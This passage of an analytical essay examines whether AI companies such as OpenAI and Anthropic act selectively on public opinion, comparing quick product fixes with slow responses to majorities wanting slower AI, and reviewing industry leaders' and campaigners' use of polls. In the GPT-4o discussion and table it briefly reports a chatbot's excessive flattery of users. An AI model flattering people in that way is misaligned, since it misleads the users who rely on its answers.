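| State laws, Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Same majorities: sought weaker enforcement, then leaned towards the amended bill | None comparable | Too thin |
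| Pace, OpenAI, 2023–2026 | Majorities for slower AI: backed a slowdown in September 2026, for technical reasons | Warmer chatbot: built into new models within six months | Slower on caution, but the requests differ in kind |
| Pace, Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Same majorities: called for a slowdown in September 2026, for technical reasons | Cures for diseases: more medical work, partly to earn trust | Possible difference in the reason given |

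Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, but the test can't be applied to them because these cases include no request that either company received for something else.

The GPT-4o row is the closest match, because both requests came from users of the same product within a few months. OpenAI responded to both about equally fast. However, excessive flattery was embarrassing as well as unsafe, so the company had a business reason to remove it. The row shows that OpenAI will act quickly on a cautious request when it has little to lose by doing so.

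The delay was far longer on the pace of AI development. Public Citizen lists a YouGov poll from August 2023, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, just over three years later. There was no popular request for faster AI to compare this with, since only 2% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly. The quick responses in the table all concern products, while the slow ones concern company strategy or law, where the public asked only for caution. OpenAI may therefore be discounting caution in particular or any public view about its strategy.

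In Anthropic's own survey of 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 44% chose putting safety before growth as one of their top three ways to make AI serve humanity. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei said in August that Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine to improve public trust. A month later, he justified slower progress on technical grounds rather than by citing public opinion. This is weak evidence that Anthropic discounts public caution selectively, because Amodei hoped to cure diseases long before the survey, and Anthropic did present its proposals for safety testing alongside the survey results.

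### What industry leaders say about public worry

The most dismissive explanation for public worry about AI is that campaigners created it. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto "czar", blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He cited the same figures at Davos in January 2026, where he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

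Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports a similar view from Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the industry's super PACs. He called Alex Bores, the New York candidate the PACs opposed, a tool of effective altruists and warned against "populist distractions".

People worry more about job losses than about extinction, which is not what we should expect if donors worried about extinction had created the public's fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same argument to Roytburg in reply to Sacks. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people worried about job losses, and people mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Newcomer, a technology newsletter, reviewed 13 polls in April 2026 and also found that job loss was by far the biggest fear. American donors also don't explain why Italians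 are as concerned about AI as Americans are. Campaigns may have added to public worry, but the gap between China and the United States can't show by how much, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

The companies themselves may have done more to frighten people. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that people expect terrible things from AI partly because those selling it predicted them. He cites Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years.

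Jensen Huang of Nvidia also blames prominent people for frightening the public, but he thinks their warnings are wrong. In January 2026 he said that respected figures had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", and that company leaders who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" (Slashdot). In July he called predictions of humanity's end and of mass job losses "complete nonsense" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). In September he suggested that the industry was stirring up fears about cybersecurity to sell new products. Erik Gordon, a business professor, told Axios that Huang was serving his own interests but also seemed genuinely optimistic.

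OpenAI's leaders treat public worry mainly as a failure to explain or share AI's benefits. In April 2026, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about AI (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better…’*). A month later, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he warned that politics could crush the companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. Sam Altman said in August that the industry had explained AI's benefits badly, but that "some skepticism of rapid change" was probably good for society, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026).

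Amodei came closest to saying the public was right. In the August statement Ma reports, he described AI's risks as ones that people "instinctively understand are real". He attributed distrust of AI to a long-standing suspicion of companies and governments, which he thought advertising could not remove. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He also said that curing cancer would build more trust than an advertisement promising to cure it.

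The people who dismiss public worry outright are a chip seller, a political adviser and a super PAC spokesman, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic accept at least some of it. But the remedies Altman, Lehane and Amodei offered that spring and summer were better explanations, shared wealth and medical results. Voters might welcome all three and still not get the slower AI they want.

The companies were paying attention to public opinion. On 10 September Axios described them as in "full panic" about it, and said their worst fear was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Two days later the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. Public pressure may have influenced that decision more than their stated reasons suggest. However, an Anthropic researcher had resigned the same week with a warning that AI could soon destroy humanity, so the timing doesn't show which pressure influenced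 the labs.

### More than a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and some people in the industry think this matters more than any poll. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed negative polls, blaming slanted questions and a hostile press. He points instead to how fast use is growing and how many people keep coming back. Some polls by campaign groups are slanted, but independent pollsters such as Pew also find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

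The argument from use rests on confusing a choice people make for themselves with one a whole society makes. A woman who drives to work at 70 miles an hour, like everyone around her, may still want a speed limit of 60. If she slows down alone, she arrives late and lorries tailgate her, and the road becomes no safer. Her daily drive shows that she prefers having a car to not having one, but it doesn't show what speed limit she wants.

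Surveys that ask about both use and opinion show that AI can be widely used and still unpopular. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Americans strongly disliked AI in a March 2026 NBC News poll. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT or Copilot in the past month, according to a passage quoted in *Does Society Even Want AI?* (Nick R.J., 2026). In Pew's surveys, 49% of adults use chatbots and 2% say AI is advancing too slowly. Even if everyone in that 2% uses chatbots, they make up only about 4% of chatbot users (2 ÷ 49). Many users may be happy with the current pace, but very few think AI should speed up.

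People don't always use AI by choice. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, which appear whether or not people asked for them. An employee may use a chatbot because her manager expects it. 404 Media makes a similar point about social media in reply to Andreessen's investment firm, saying that parents may join Facebook or WhatsApp because their children's school uses it, even if they don't like it.

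Heavy use shows that people get something from the product. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. The people chatbots help would lose something under a ban, so their use is good evidence against one, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast AI should be developed. Searching for information is the most common use, and most people who look up a recipe with a chatbot would hardly notice if the next model came out six months later.

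The best evidence that using AI makes people less cautious about it comes from Anthropic's survey, in which the heaviest users were less likely than other people to want AI slowed or stopped. Anthropic suggests that these users may show where mainstream opinion is heading as more people use AI. But nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, so many may have been enthusiastic about AI before they started using it. Across age groups, higher use goes with more pessimism. Pew found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

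Industry leaders don't always treat AI use as a measure of what people want. TechSpot reports that in August 2026 Altman seemed to attribute AI's slower-than-expected spread partly to people's habits. He and Andreessen may disagree. But if high use counts as approval and low use as habit, no usage figure could show that the public has doubts.

### Innocent explanations

A company can change its own chatbot but can't slow an industry by itself. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o without anyone's agreement, whereas a developer that pauses alone may only lose its lead to a rival. The events of 12 September fit this explanation, because four companies that rarely agree took the same position within hours once none of them had to take it alone.

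But this doesn't explain why companies delay steps they can take alone, such as the independent safety testing that most Americans want. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked with outside testers before, but they didn't commit to giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's until September 2026, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

Another explanation is that complaints about products are easier to act on. "Bring back GPT-4o" is a request for a single action, and anyone can check whether the company has taken it. "AI is moving too fast" leaves open which model to delay and for how long. However, developers know how to make vague wishes specific. OpenAI did this for chatbot replies in its collective alignment study, and it could have asked a similar group to choose among several possible delays after showing them the likely benefits and drawbacks of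 each.

Commercial interest may explain the pattern best. Restoring GPT-4o pleased paying customers, while a slowdown would lose sales. If cost matters more to OpenAI than caution, it would probably act on cheap requests for caution and resist expensive requests that have little to do with AI's dangers. It acted on a cheap request when it removed the flattery. Opposition to data centres is an example of the expensive kind, since it is often about electricity bills, water use and noise.

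In a Gallup poll released in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). Altman acknowledged in August that people hate them, "right now, at least". The same month, OpenAI agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio, and the executive in charge of its computing said that "if anything" it should have bought a lot more. So OpenAI also resisted a popular request that was mostly about something other than AI safety. How much a request would cost OpenAI predicts its response better than whether the request was cautious, but this is based on only a handful of cases from one company, and some opponents of data centres do want to slow AI.

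The same explanation might apply to Anthropic's call for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the call. A company in front has less to lose if everyone slows down. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, but doesn't conclude that Amodei was insincere.

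If developers discount public caution out of commercial interest, they aren't showing special contempt for cautious people, but those people still get less of what they ask for whenever caution is expensive. The remedy depends on the cause. Better evidence about what people know might change developers' minds if they thought the public too ignorant to have a useful opinion, but if the obstacle is cost, a law that makes every competitor bear the same cost is more likely to work.

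### Campaigners and the polls they leave out

Campaigners for caution can be selective too. In its April 2026 polling memo, Public Citizen reported Gallup's finding that most Americans would accept slower AI to keep safety rules, but left out that almost as many wanted the United States to have the more advanced AI. Both answers came from the same respondents, so the quality of the evidence can't explain the omission.

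The memo also exaggerates what the polls show. It begins by saying that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists are about regulation, trust or particular uses of AI. In one of them, by the Future of Life Institute, only 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed. The memo does include an Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down but 76% felt that people need to keep up with it.

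The memo lists more than 20 polls but none that show how AI ranks among voters' concerns. Three months earlier, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. In September, a new organisation launched by Bores commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of them said AI was moving too fast, but that AI came last of 13 issues they cared about.

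A majority opinion still counts when it has a low ranking, but the ranking affects how much weight a politician or company should give it, so a campaigner who cites the majority should also mention the ranking. Some groups don't hide inconvenient views. The AI Policy Institute, for example, let a sceptic of regulation help write one of its polls on SB 1047.

The public worries more about jobs than about catastrophe, which is a further problem for the groups most worried about catastrophe. Adelstein used this difference to argue that donors had not created the public's fears, but it also means that the public doesn't share the donors' priorities. Suppose a call-centre worker wants AI slowed until she can retrain. The Future of Life Institute can fairly count her among those who want slower AI, but it can't assume that a ban on superintelligence is her first priority. A law requiring tests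 for biological weapons wouldn't protect her job.
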